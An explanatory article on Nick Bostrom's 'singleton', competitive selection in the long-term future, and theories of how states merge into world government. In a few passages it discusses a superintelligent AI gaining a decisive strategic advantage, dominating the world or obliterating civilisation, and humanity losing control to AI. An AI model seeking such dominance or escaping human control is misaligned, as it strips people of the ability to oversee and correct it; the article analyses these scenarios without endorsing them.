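# The singleton scenario: whether one dominant power could form and end competition

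## What a singleton is and which kinds of competition it could end

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. In set theory, the word means a set with only one member. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a political sense in informal remarks in 2002, which he developed into a short paper published in a philosophy journal in 2006. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, the agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

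No such order has ever existed. The world has some two hundred states, and no authority above them can reliably force any of them to obey. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably replace this arrangement, while others expect power to stay divided. The disagreement matters because rivals with no authority above them can push one another into results that none of them wanted, such as an arms race, and a singleton could stop this. It could also be a tyranny with nobody outside it to resist.

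The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *World Government* (2006) traces the wish for one power over everyone back to ancient thought, and defines world government as all humankind united under one common political authority. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that when two rulers of equal rank fall out, someone with wider jurisdiction has to judge between them, so there must be a ruler over all the others. Bostrom's concept of a singleton is more abstract than Dante's monarch, and includes world government as one type among many.

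### The forms it could take

A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, could also be one if it were so powerful that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom adds the "transcending upload", a biological mind that is transferred to a computer, is enhanced until it is superintelligent, and then comes to dominate the world.

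Two of his types have no ruler. In one, every sufficiently advanced individual or culture comes to accept fundamentally the same values or goals, and the values together with everyone who holds them count as the "agency". This has to mean that everyone wants the same outcome, because two princes who each want the throne for themselves also have matching goals, in a sense, but will fight over it.

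The other is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose its followers must give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people have joined, and if members can check on one another well enough, outsiders do better by joining, so the code can spread until everyone has adopted it. Bostrom also requires the code to prescribe enough to coordinate behaviour towards goals at the level of world society, which a universal rule of politeness would not do.

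All these kinds of singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses out. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a future race to colonise space that uses up the resources the racers are after. The economist Robin Hanson's model predicts that outcome if there is no singleton. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, says that for a singleton to exist, humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent. That is a useful test for singletons without a ruler, which can't be identified by a capital city or a head of state.

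A singleton is defined by having the final say, so the term covers both good and catastrophic ones and leaves open how much the agency would do with its power. A singleton might contain many different independent agents pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide its goals. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the familiar faults of large human bureaucracies, since only some would. A singleton might also obliterate civilisation on coming to power, as Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues point out in *Singleton*.

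### What falls short

A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within its reach. The colonies could threaten or compete with it, making it one of several powers at the top. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi similarly uses "world government" to mean one that covers any places in space that humans or their successors control. He also credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem of competition would return each time civilisations from different planets met.

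Alliances are harder to classify. Bostrom's definition doesn't require a single state, so a permanent alliance that acted as one and could stop its members from breaking away would seem to qualify, but not one that members could leave or defy without much consequence. Many real cases would fall in between. Assadi, starting from Max Weber's definition of the state as the holder of a monopoly on legitimate violence, says he cannot tell whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789). A worldwide confederation of that kind would raise the same doubt.

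A singleton is most likely to be confused with the "unipolar" world of international relations. In debates about the long-term future, a unipolar outcome is one in which a single power holds the highest level of control, and a multipolar outcome is one in which several do. International relations scholars use a much weaker definition. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) calls a system unipolar if one state's share of capabilities puts it unambiguously in a class by itself. Its example is the United States, which in 2006 accounted for about a quarter of the world's economic output and 46 percent of its military spending. The paper distinguishes unipolarity from empire and hegemony, because a state can have the most resources without being able to make others obey. It notes that other powers could still contest American forces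 in or near their homelands.

The unipolar system that the political scientist Nuno Monteiro describes in *Unrest Assured* is even further from a singleton. It is anarchical, so the other states are the leader's legal equals and keep significant freedom of action. Some can even deter the leader, meaning that they have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. Monteiro puts all eight of the other nuclear powers in this group, including North Korea. By his count, the United States, the sole great power, was at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War ended.

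A state that could prevent any threat to its supremacy would not have to tolerate eight others able to deter it. If the leading state grew until it controlled the external behaviour of every other state, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system hierarchical. That would be much closer to a singleton, but it might still fall short. A hegemon could control how states treat one another while having little say over what happens inside them, and Bostrom's second power covers things like taxation.

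### Competition at the top and competition under rules

Singletons matter to arguments about competition because competition comes in two sorts, and only one of them is incompatible with a singleton.

Top-level competition is rivalry among powers with no authority above them. Two countries deciding whether to allow a cheap chemical process that poisons rivers are in this position, because each has to consider what it will lose if it bans the process and the other doesn't. Two chemical companies in the same country also compete for customers, but under a legislature that permits their rivalry and can change its terms. The legislature can ban the process for both companies at once, so neither loses ground to the other by complying.

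In 1756, Rousseau wrote that people live under law with their fellow citizens but remain "in the state of nature as regards the rest of the world". He thought this combination was worse than having no states at all, because in guarding against private wars people had started national wars that were a thousand times more terrible. Hobbes, writing a century earlier, was less troubled by anarchy among states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, he thought it caused less misery than anarchy among individuals because sovereign states protect their subjects' industry, which makes the case for one power above all states correspondingly weaker.

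Assadi distinguishes kinds of competition by their origin. Businesses compete for customers and politicians for votes because somebody set up markets and elections for a purpose. Other competition emerges from uncoordinated actions and serves no coherent purpose. This distinction mostly matches the one between top-level and permitted competition. A black market is an exception, because it emerges without anyone planning it but exists under a state that could in principle suppress it.

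A singleton ends top-level competition by definition, since if two powers are still contending for supremacy, neither is a singleton. It could still allow all competition below that level. Bostrom even imagines a machine singleton deliberately running evolutionary processes to increase the diversity inside its domain. But the singleton could change the rules of this competition or stop it, and Bostrom's evolutionary argument for a singleton relies on this ability. Assadi notes that a world government would make it possible to avoid a future dictated by competition, but would not guarantee it.

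Rules alone don't end top-level competition. Kant proposed a federation of free states that would keep the peace without acquiring "any power like that of a state". Its members would still be in top-level competition, even if they all followed its rules. The same is largely true of today's global institutions. Assadi's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it judges to be building bombs in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cannot use force against a state that refuses to comply. Assadi thinks that if such bodies could enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government.

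Ending competition between states would also remove a way of correcting bad government. When a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, and the example of better-run societies may encourage reform. Bostrom counts the loss of these correctives among the main disadvantages of a singleton, because a bad one would have no societies outside it. A good one might maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce the danger. But that variety would last only as long as the singleton allowed it, so it would not give the same protection as rivals the singleton could not remove.

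### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom also gave a name to the forecast that intelligent life from Earth will sooner or later come together in a singleton. He regards this hypothesis as an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". He gives no date or more exact probability, and he offers about a page of considerations.

He sees several ways a singleton could form. Political organisation has grown in scale from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and if the trend continues it ends in a single unit. Or one agency could gain a decisive technological lead, in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), and use it to prevent anyone else from catching up. Support for a singleton could also build gradually as coordination problems become more pressing. A catastrophe might speed this up,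 since the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. He thinks better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton form, while wide use of cryptography could hinder the kinds that depend on strong central control.

A singleton could form through a large enough technological lead. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which means that its holder is so far ahead, in technology and in other respects, that it could dominate the world completely. In *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to the relevant chapter, the researcher Katja Grace (2014) separates the question of whether an AI project would gain this advantage from whether it would then use it to form a singleton. A government, for example, might be able to rule the world and choose not to. The lead required also depends on the opposition. The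 Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* (2023) notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. A decisive strategic advantage also requires more than the ability to cause a catastrophe, since an AI that destroyed humanity and itself in the same attack would not have dominated the world.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. Assadi defines it as AI that can perform almost all human labour more cheaply or more effectively than humans can. Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes two broad forms it could take. A hard takeoff is swift and radical, with machines improving themselves in accelerating cycles, while a soft takeoff is much slower and more incremental.

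The speed of takeoff determines how much a head start matters. If the leading project is six months ahead of the next and takeoff lasts ten years, the follower reaches each stage six months later and is never very far behind. If takeoff lasts six weeks, the leader finishes before the follower begins. Even then, power might not be concentrated in one group. Grace points out that copies of a single AI system might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different people would control different copies.

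People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about the forecast. Bostrom extrapolates the growth of political units to its limit, while Assadi adds that no single state has ever ruled the whole world. On sudden leads, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in a contribution to Grace's guide that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to gain that kind of lead, so anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton perpetually stable. Unless it were very durable, the hypothesis would settle little about the long run. By Assadi's reckoning, a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up into competing states would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth can still support life.

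## The argument that only a singleton could stop competitive selection

Bostrom's interest in singletons comes largely from an argument about evolution. Evolution turned single cells into conscious, reasoning animals, and many people assume that biological, cultural and technological change will go on producing things worth having. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) calls this the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. One of his objections is that past progress may have been luck. Suppose life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose. Anyone able to think about the question would still be living on one of the exceptions, so a successful past is poor evidence that success was likely.

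Bostrom's other objection is that even a reliable trend towards greater complexity and intelligence could have a terrible outcome. He argues that if competition leads to one by default, only a singleton could prevent it, though he doesn't predict such an outcome.

### Two futures full of intelligence

The first of Bostrom's two scenarios, the "mindless outsourcers", involves uploads, or human minds running on computers. Engineers learn to separate an upload's mental abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of knowing arithmetic itself. It can also rent language skills, and eventually an executive module that scans its goals and manages its life. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more, which pushes everyone towards standard parts. Uploads that keep doing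 things for themselves are less efficient, and over time those that outsource displace them.

There may eventually be no place in this economy for anything like a human mind. Minds with a human range of abilities might stay competitive if mental modules worked well only when tailored to one another, but Bostrom sees no strong reason to count on this. The human design may be the best one only for brains made of neurons. The result could be a society with great wealth and intricate technology but no conscious beings. Bostrom wouldn't mind machines replacing biological people if the machines had experiences that mattered, but in this scenario they have none, so nobody benefits from the wealth.

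In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers are conscious but have lost most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship because the dispositions behind them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but these dispositions may not help in future. The fittest way of life could be unbroken drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

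### Why present life is a poor guide

Most people today spend a lot of time on things that do nothing for their reproductive success. Bostrom attributes this to an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which inherited dispositions no longer fit the conditions people live in. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men want to do this. Couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. If technology and society froze in their present state, selection would gradually favour people who wanted offspring for their own sake or disliked birth control. Culture could raise birth rates sooner than genetic change would. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman in a 1953 study that Bostrom cites.

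Modern prosperity depends on this disequilibrium. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, and population growth has been held down because people don't want the maximum number of children and children take many years to grow up. Uploads could remove both limits. A copy is an adult from the start, so a population of uploads might double in days. Even an economy expanding into space at the speed of light couldn't keep pace, because the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time while the population grew exponentially. Unless something restricted copying, average income would fall until most uploads could no longer afford to make copies.

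Assadi gives another reason why the present may be misleading. Technology has changed so quickly in recent centuries that the practices best suited to one stage have not had time to spread everywhere before the next stage. Societies can therefore make choices that put them at a disadvantage without being outcompeted. His example, which he admits is controversial, is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. If technology stops improving, there will be enough time for selection to eliminate such choices.

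Art and play might survive as advertising. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow and carry it, and people sometimes show off in a similar way. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much art or play. Many natural displays serve to attract mates, and uploads that reproduce by copying need no mates. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would give better proof of its abilities and use fewer resources. The displays that survived might also not be worth having. Competing Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth in potlatch ceremonies.

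### Losing without shrinking

Bostrom calls agents that are conscious and do things for enjoyment "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. They could lose to their competitors in two ways. The competitors might gradually take over their resources until no eudaemonic agents were left. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept falling.

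A calculation shows how the second kind of defeat works. Suppose two powers start equal. The first puts everything it can into growth and grows by 5 percent a year. The second spends more on things it values, such as leisure and music, and grows by 4 percent. After *t* years the first power's share of the total is 1 / (1 + (1.04/1.05)^*t*).

| Years | First power's share | Second power's share | Second power's size compared with its start |
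|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 72% | 28% | about 50 times |
| 250 | 92% | 8% | about 18,000 times |
| 500 | 99% | 1% | about 330 million times |

The second power never shrinks, and nobody attacks it. If it started out larger, that would only delay the result, because the first power's size relative to the second doubles about every 72 years. Even if the second power began ten times as large as the first, the first would overtake it after about 240 years.

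Neither power could grow this much within a limited territory. Once they had claimed all the free resources, one could grow only at the other's expense or by using its own resources better, and the second power might start to lose what it had. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever, but he thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if they could, because the fitness-maximisers would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported good lives. Someone who only wants flourishing to continue somewhere might still be satisfied, since after a century the second power is fifty times richer than when it started. Bostrom's verdict depends on giving great weight to the good lives that could have existed but didn't.

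### Why a local power can't solve the problem

Bostrom sees only two possible solutions. The first is to prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising. Checking each copy against the original could make random mutations very rare, but an agent's character can also change through learning, enhancement or new combinations of modules. Preventing all such change might require a static society, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself. In any case, some people alive now would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it gave them an advantage, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

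The other solution is to change which traits succeed, as laws and institutions already do to some extent. A society could ban outsourcing, but it would lose the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. The dangerous agents are those that reduce the total room for eudaemonic ones. Many other agents would be harmless or useful, so the aim would not be to eliminate all of them. Robots that owned property but felt nothing, for example, might even increase total wealth so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more.

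People who value flourishing could in principle pay for it themselves, without taxes or subsidies. Bostrom doubts that they would pay enough. A million people might want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each would know that one contribution made almost no difference, and would spend the money on something else. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might also steal from eudaemonic ones or get governments to write laws in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents might change their minds, or have descendants who didn't share their values.

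Somebody therefore has to impose the taxes and subsidies, and a single country can't do so safely while it has rivals. In the example above, the second power's policy lowers its annual growth by one percentage point. The policy may have solved the problem among its own citizens, but selection now acts on countries instead of individuals, and the second power is losing to a country that hasn't tried. This selection could have an effect long before the restrained country was overrun, because a government that expected to fall behind might abandon its policy at once.

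A singleton has no external competitors, so it would not be selected against at a higher level for growing more slowly than it could. It could give up the percentage point of growth indefinitely, provided that it also stopped rivals from developing inside it.

Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents might survive a war without a singleton. Advanced agents might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. Eudaemonic agents that joined the winning side would then be safe from their allies after the war. But a permanent alliance with no remaining rivals is a kind of singleton, and Bostrom would rather create one without fighting a war first. Even so, he treats what to promote now as a separate question, because a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

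### Other ways to escape competition

Assadi is less sure that a singleton is the only solution. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, so his concept is broader than Bostrom's two scenarios. The spread of farming is a plausible precedent.

Farming produced more food than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farmers could support larger populations. As their numbers grew, they came into conflict with hunter-gatherers over land, and the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody was in a position to choose.

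In his view, any of three conditions could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but have bad long-term effects.

The second is strong multilateral coordination, in which separate powers agree to hold back and keep to the agreement. Assadi's model is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s the fishers there limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, spaced so that boats wouldn't interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good places. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. States have managed something similar without a common ruler, notably in cutting the use of CFC gases, which were damaging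 the ozone layer.

Coordination is harder when the parties must give up power. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war between them. They could divide the disputed territory in that proportion and avoid fighting. But the first country would then be stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. Machines that the two sides built together to enforce a treaty might help, but each side would have to trust the other's engineers. In a 2015 programming contest, for example, entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked innocent but secretly gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would let a country take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

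How far this condition conflicts with Bostrom's "only" depends partly on how a singleton is defined. Coordination that covered every important competitive practice, and that nobody could profitably abandon, would probably count as one. An agreement on one matter, like the one at Alanya, would not, because it would leave the parties free to compete in every other way.

Assadi's third condition, a strong defensive advantage, is a real alternative to a singleton. If defence is much easier than attack, a group can live as it likes without worrying about stronger neighbours. The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, may be an example. They kept hunting and gathering while farmers took over the continents, because for a long time no farming society had ships that could reach them.

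The same example shows the limits of defence, since the Andamanese kept their islands but farmers got nearly everything else. Defence can prevent the first kind of defeat that Bostrom describes, in which rivals take what a group already has, but it doesn't by itself prevent the second, in which faster-growing rivals claim everything that nobody owns yet. A group would fully meet Assadi's condition only if it could ignore its competitors without giving up its say over the future.

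Assadi turns the three conditions into a formula for people who think that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all of them fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

This is a lower bound because a world government might exist without stopping competition. If the probabilities were, for illustration, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their product would be 0.21, so the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 21 percent. Assadi also adjusts for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If that chance were 10 percent, the lower bound would fall to about 19 percent.

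He doesn't defend any particular numbers. The formula is more useful for showing how confident an optimist has to be. Someone who thought each condition 80 percent likely, even after the earlier ones had failed, would put the chance that all three fail at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Anyone less confident than that would find the possibility hard to dismiss.

### The race for unclaimed space

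The largest supply of unclaimed resources is in space, and *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models what a race for it might look like. Colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands safely uses the local resources to grow into a colony, which then launches its own seeds. An oasis belongs to whoever gets there first, because property rights would be hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The colonists can begin with all sorts of values, but after enough generations, the only ones left at the front are those whose values led them to move at the fastest pace they could sustain.

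Let *x* be the distance between successive settlements, *T* the time between successive landings, and *G* the average number of seeds from each colony that survive. At the frontier, selection favors the strategy with the highest speed, *x*/*T*, for which *G* is at least 1, since below that the colonists would die out. At that speed, *G* is exactly 1. If it were higher, the number of colonists at the frontier would be growing, and some could launch a little earlier, accept fewer surviving seeds and pull ahead, so their descendants would become the new frontier. So on average, only one of all the seeds that leave an oasis survives to settle another.

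In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He developed the model partly to see whether such a wave could already have passed through this part of the universe without leaving obvious signs. He acknowledges that it largely ignores slower waves of colonists with different preferences and leaves out coordination between colonies.

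Hanson (2008) argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that coordination to prevent the race has to be in place around the time that competitive interstellar colonisation becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, richer and more advanced latecomers can overtake any colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows, a fast-moving frontier gets beyond the reach of threats and rewards from home, so a singleton formed after that would be too late. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone wide colonisation until it knew how to make colonists and all their descendants want to obey its basic laws. Hanson is less hopeful, writing in *Will Design Escape Selection?* that a world government strong enough to manage competition would probably prevent interstellar colonisation altogether, because colonies would threaten its control.

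The forecast also depends on how far a seed can travel. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one quick voyage, so colonists have to stop often, and selection can act at every stop. *Space races* contrasts his model with one of long-range colonisation, which takes few generations and so would give selection less opportunity to change the colonists' values. Hanson gives at least a 5 percent chance that his whole set of assumptions applies well to at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants in a million years.

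### Whether patient agents would lose

In Hanson's later version of the model, other values could also survive. Colonists could stay competitive for a long time while occasionally leaving a few people behind to settle an oasis for good. Invading a developed oasis would usually not be worth the effort, so the settlers could keep it. Life far behind the frontier would then depend on who had stayed, and Hanson thinks selection would act only weakly against leaving settlers behind.

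Paul Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman go further and question whether good values are a competitive disadvantage at all. Assadi traces the argument to Shulman in 2012 and credits Christiano with elaborating it in 2013. Suppose one civilisation wants to fill the universe with happy people and another only wants to expand. The first has every reason to expand just as fast, because the second will take whatever the first leaves unclaimed. It can start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. This plan need not slow it down much, because a self-replicating probe already has to carry an enormous amount of information, and instructions for what to do after the expansion would add very little.

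Christiano applies the same reasoning to competition in general. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) describes Christiano's explanation of why evolution has so often seemed to reward selfishness. Animals mostly follow short-term drives, so those that like gaining power gain it, while those that like helping others spend their resources on helping. An agent that plans for the distant future will see that it needs power to achieve its goals later, whatever they are. Christiano concludes that "what natural selection selects for is patience". Patient investors, for example, earn higher returns and eventually own more.

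In the growth example, a patient second power would put off its spending, grow at 5 percent and keep its half of the total. This undermines Bostrom's assumption that eudaemonic agents must fall behind. But the race still wouldn't be pleasant, because the two powers might live in much the same way until it ended. The plan works only if the race does end, since otherwise the second power would have to keep postponing the things it valued. Assadi mentions that the race could end in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of the universe will have put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach.

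The plan also requires values to stay the same during the wait. Assadi thinks AGI systems might manage this, since they need not age or die, could use error correction to protect their goals, and could perhaps be reset if those goals drifted. Bostrom is more doubtful that anyone could foresee how minds will change as they learn and gain new abilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the problem in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He thinks its hardest form is the possibility that good values have inherent disadvantages in competition. For instance, an agent that insisted on staying conscious throughout the race would be at a disadvantage, however patient it was, if unconscious systems did the same work with fewer resources.

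Tomasik accepts that selection might not eliminate altruism completely, but he expects altruism to remain a minority value. Much of today's altruism comes from emotions that selection could still remove. Corporations and states also plan strategically, and he doesn't see how thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace them. Rich egoists can invest in AGI companies and try to influence the values of the systems those companies build. Egoists who expected to live for billions of years would be as patient as any altruist. Tomasik is also wary of this style of argument, because it is often easy to construct a convincing theory for either of two opposite conclusions. His starting guess is that the future mix of egoism and altruism will roughly resemble the mix among powerful people today.

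Patient people can have far worse aims than self-interest. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, which describes how groups' shares of a population change. A group's share *x* changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *f̄*), where *f* is the rate at which its values spread and *f̄* is the population's average rate. In one run, patient people with good values start at 1 percent of the population and have a rate of 1.5. Fanatics who care just as much about the future start at 0.2 percent with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The first group rises to just over 20 percent and then declines, while the fanatics keep gaining. Crawford chose these rates for illustration and thinks it implausible that either group would always spread faster, but argues that nobody has a principled way of predicting which would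 spread faster over the long run.

So patience might save good values from elimination without giving their holders control. It also wouldn't prevent a wasteful race. Two equally patient civilisations might each keep half of the stars, but both would have used up resources to stop the other from getting ahead. Under a singleton, or an agreement both could trust, they could have divided the stars beforehand and used those resources to create the lives they wanted.

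## The argument that states will merge into one world government

Competition between groups might eventually produce a singleton. Big groups tend to beat small ones, so centuries of rivalry could leave fewer and larger powers until only one remained. This could happen without anyone planning it or gaining a sudden lead. Most arguments for a gradual route to world government rely on this idea, on the gains from cooperation, or on both.

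### Defeat with no escape

In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro tried to explain why people who had always lived in independent villages began to form states. In 1953 he had done fieldwork among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who lived in a single self-governing village of about 145 people. According to his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, their farming was more productive than that of the Inca, whose empire had some ten million people. The Kuikuru were a counterexample to a common view at the time of his 1970 paper, that farming led to states by producing surplus food, which freed some people to become artisans, priests and eventually officials.

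The Kuikuru's neighbours in Amazonia fought often, as the Inca did, but Carneiro thought the two regions differed in what happened to the losers. Amazonian villages had plenty of forest around them, almost all of it fit for crops, so a defeated village could move away and live about as well as before. The victors couldn't easily stop it and had little reason to try, because they fought for revenge, women or prestige and seldom for land. War therefore scattered the villages and kept them independent.

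On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in short river valleys with desert on both sides, mountains at the top and the sea at the bottom. Villages grew and split until they filled the valleys. People then terraced and irrigated more land, but the population grew faster than the new fields, and villages began to fight over land. The losers had nowhere to go. If the victors let them stay, they had to pay tribute and might also lose their self-government. Villages combined into chiefdoms, each under one permanent chief. Chiefdoms conquered one another until a single power held each valley, and kingdoms covering several valleys followed.

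Carneiro called this kind of enclosure "circumscription". He admitted that his account of Peru was partly inference, but he found similarly enclosed farmland along the Nile, the Indus and the Tigris and Euphrates, and in the Valley of Mexico, where other early states arose. The Maya were a harder case because no desert or mountain range enclosed them. Carneiro (2012), in *The Circumscription Theory*, explained that surrounding villages could also block escape. Once an area was crowded, most defeated villages had neighbours on every side. A few near the edge could still leave, so states took longer to form.

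Carneiro was explaining how the first states formed, but his reasoning can be extended to the present. States now claim nearly all the habitable land on Earth, so a defeated nation can't move to empty land. In this sense the whole planet is enclosed, and it will remain so unless people can settle in space beyond the reach of governments on Earth.

Enclosure stops the losers from leaving, but the winners also have to want to rule them. The Mae Enga of highland New Guinea, one of Carneiro's own examples, drove their enemies off and took the land without making them subjects. A modern state that has little use for more farmland and fears nuclear retaliation has even less reason to absorb a rival.

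### Adding layers

Large societies also have to get millions of strangers to cooperate. In *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, Turchin and Gavrilets (2009) argue that war created the pressure to solve this problem, because larger and more cohesive groups tended to win. In a small group, people cooperate because they know one another and remember who helped whom and who cheated. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that the human brain can keep track of this for only about 150 people.

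Groups got past the limit in two ways. Shared dialects, clothes and religions let strangers recognise one another as being on the same side. Hierarchy removed the need for everyone to know everyone else, since each leader had to deal only with one superior and a few direct subordinates.

A hierarchy can keep growing by adding layers. Turchin and Gavrilets found that each unit in six historical empires had on average about eight smaller units directly below it. If a village has 300 people and every layer joins eight units together, five layers above the village are enough for about ten million people, roughly the population of France in 1100. Nine layers would be enough for 40 billion. A world government would need only a few more layers than a medieval kingdom, so size alone doesn't rule it out.

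Turchin and Gavrilets also simulated the process on a grid of villages. Subordinate villages give part of their resources to a superior, and each year the village at the top of a polity decides whether to attack its weakest neighbour. The top village's direct subordinates break away if they expect to repel the attempt to bring them back. In early runs with little war, polities kept cycling between single villages and chiefdoms of two or three levels. With intense war, polities reached six or more levels and sometimes conquered a large part of the map, but then broke up.

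Some historical evidence supports this argument. Of 65 empires that covered more than a million square kilometres before 1800, over 90 percent lay in or beside the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi, where wars between farmers and nomadic herders were especially brutal. But horsemen can cross open grassland easily, so large empires may have formed there partly because conquest was easier.

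An empire can break up along the same layers that helped to build it. When the Carolingian empire collapsed in the ninth century, it split into large kingdoms. France then split into duchies, and the duchies into counties. The French kings who later reunited the country had to start by taking individual castles.

### Gains from cooperation

The journalist Robert Wright puts more weight on cooperation in his book *Nonzero*. The title refers to non-zero-sum games, interactions such as trade from which both sides can gain. The Carnegie Endowment's *Cosmic History of Globalization* (2001) summarises his argument that people who take on more complex activities have to cooperate in more complex ways, which creates further chances for mutual gain. Wright concludes that globalisation was "in the cards" for humanity. He also hopes that economic interdependence will soon end war between states, although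 the Carnegie Endowment notes that he still considers the ability to threaten force crucial.

Mutual gains give states a good reason to agree on common rules, but a weaker reason to accept a shared government, because two countries can sign a trade treaty and keep their own armies. If trade makes war rare, it also removes one of the main reasons for wanting a world government.

### Wendt's five stages

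The international relations scholar Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argues that states will eventually merge into a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their own armies, cultures and local politics, as long as a common authority could make binding decisions about the use of force. The world state would form in five stages, each solving a problem left by the one before.

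| Stage | How states treat one another | Why it doesn't last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | As enemies without rights | The strong conquer the weak, or equals wear each other out and agree to recognise each other |
| Society of states | As legitimate rivals that may still fight limited wars | War becomes more costly, and citizens don't want to die in it |
| World society | As neighbours that settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
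| Collective security | As allies that defend one another | Any member can leave and rearm |
| World state | As members under one binding authority | Wendt expects it to be stable |

Wendt allows that the world might skip stages or slide back for a time. He guesses that a world state will emerge in 100 to 200 years, but says his argument doesn't depend on this estimate.

Two pressures drive the process, and the first is that war becomes more destructive over time. States with no authority above them have to defend themselves, so each has a reason to develop better weapons, and the others have to copy them or fall behind. Wendt borrows a comparison from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, in which states were like billiard balls before nuclear weapons and are now more like eggs.

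Wendt doesn't think fear of war is enough to make states merge. Nuclear powers can deter one another, and they may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Even if a common authority would make them all safer, each would have to trust the others before that authority existed to enforce the bargain.

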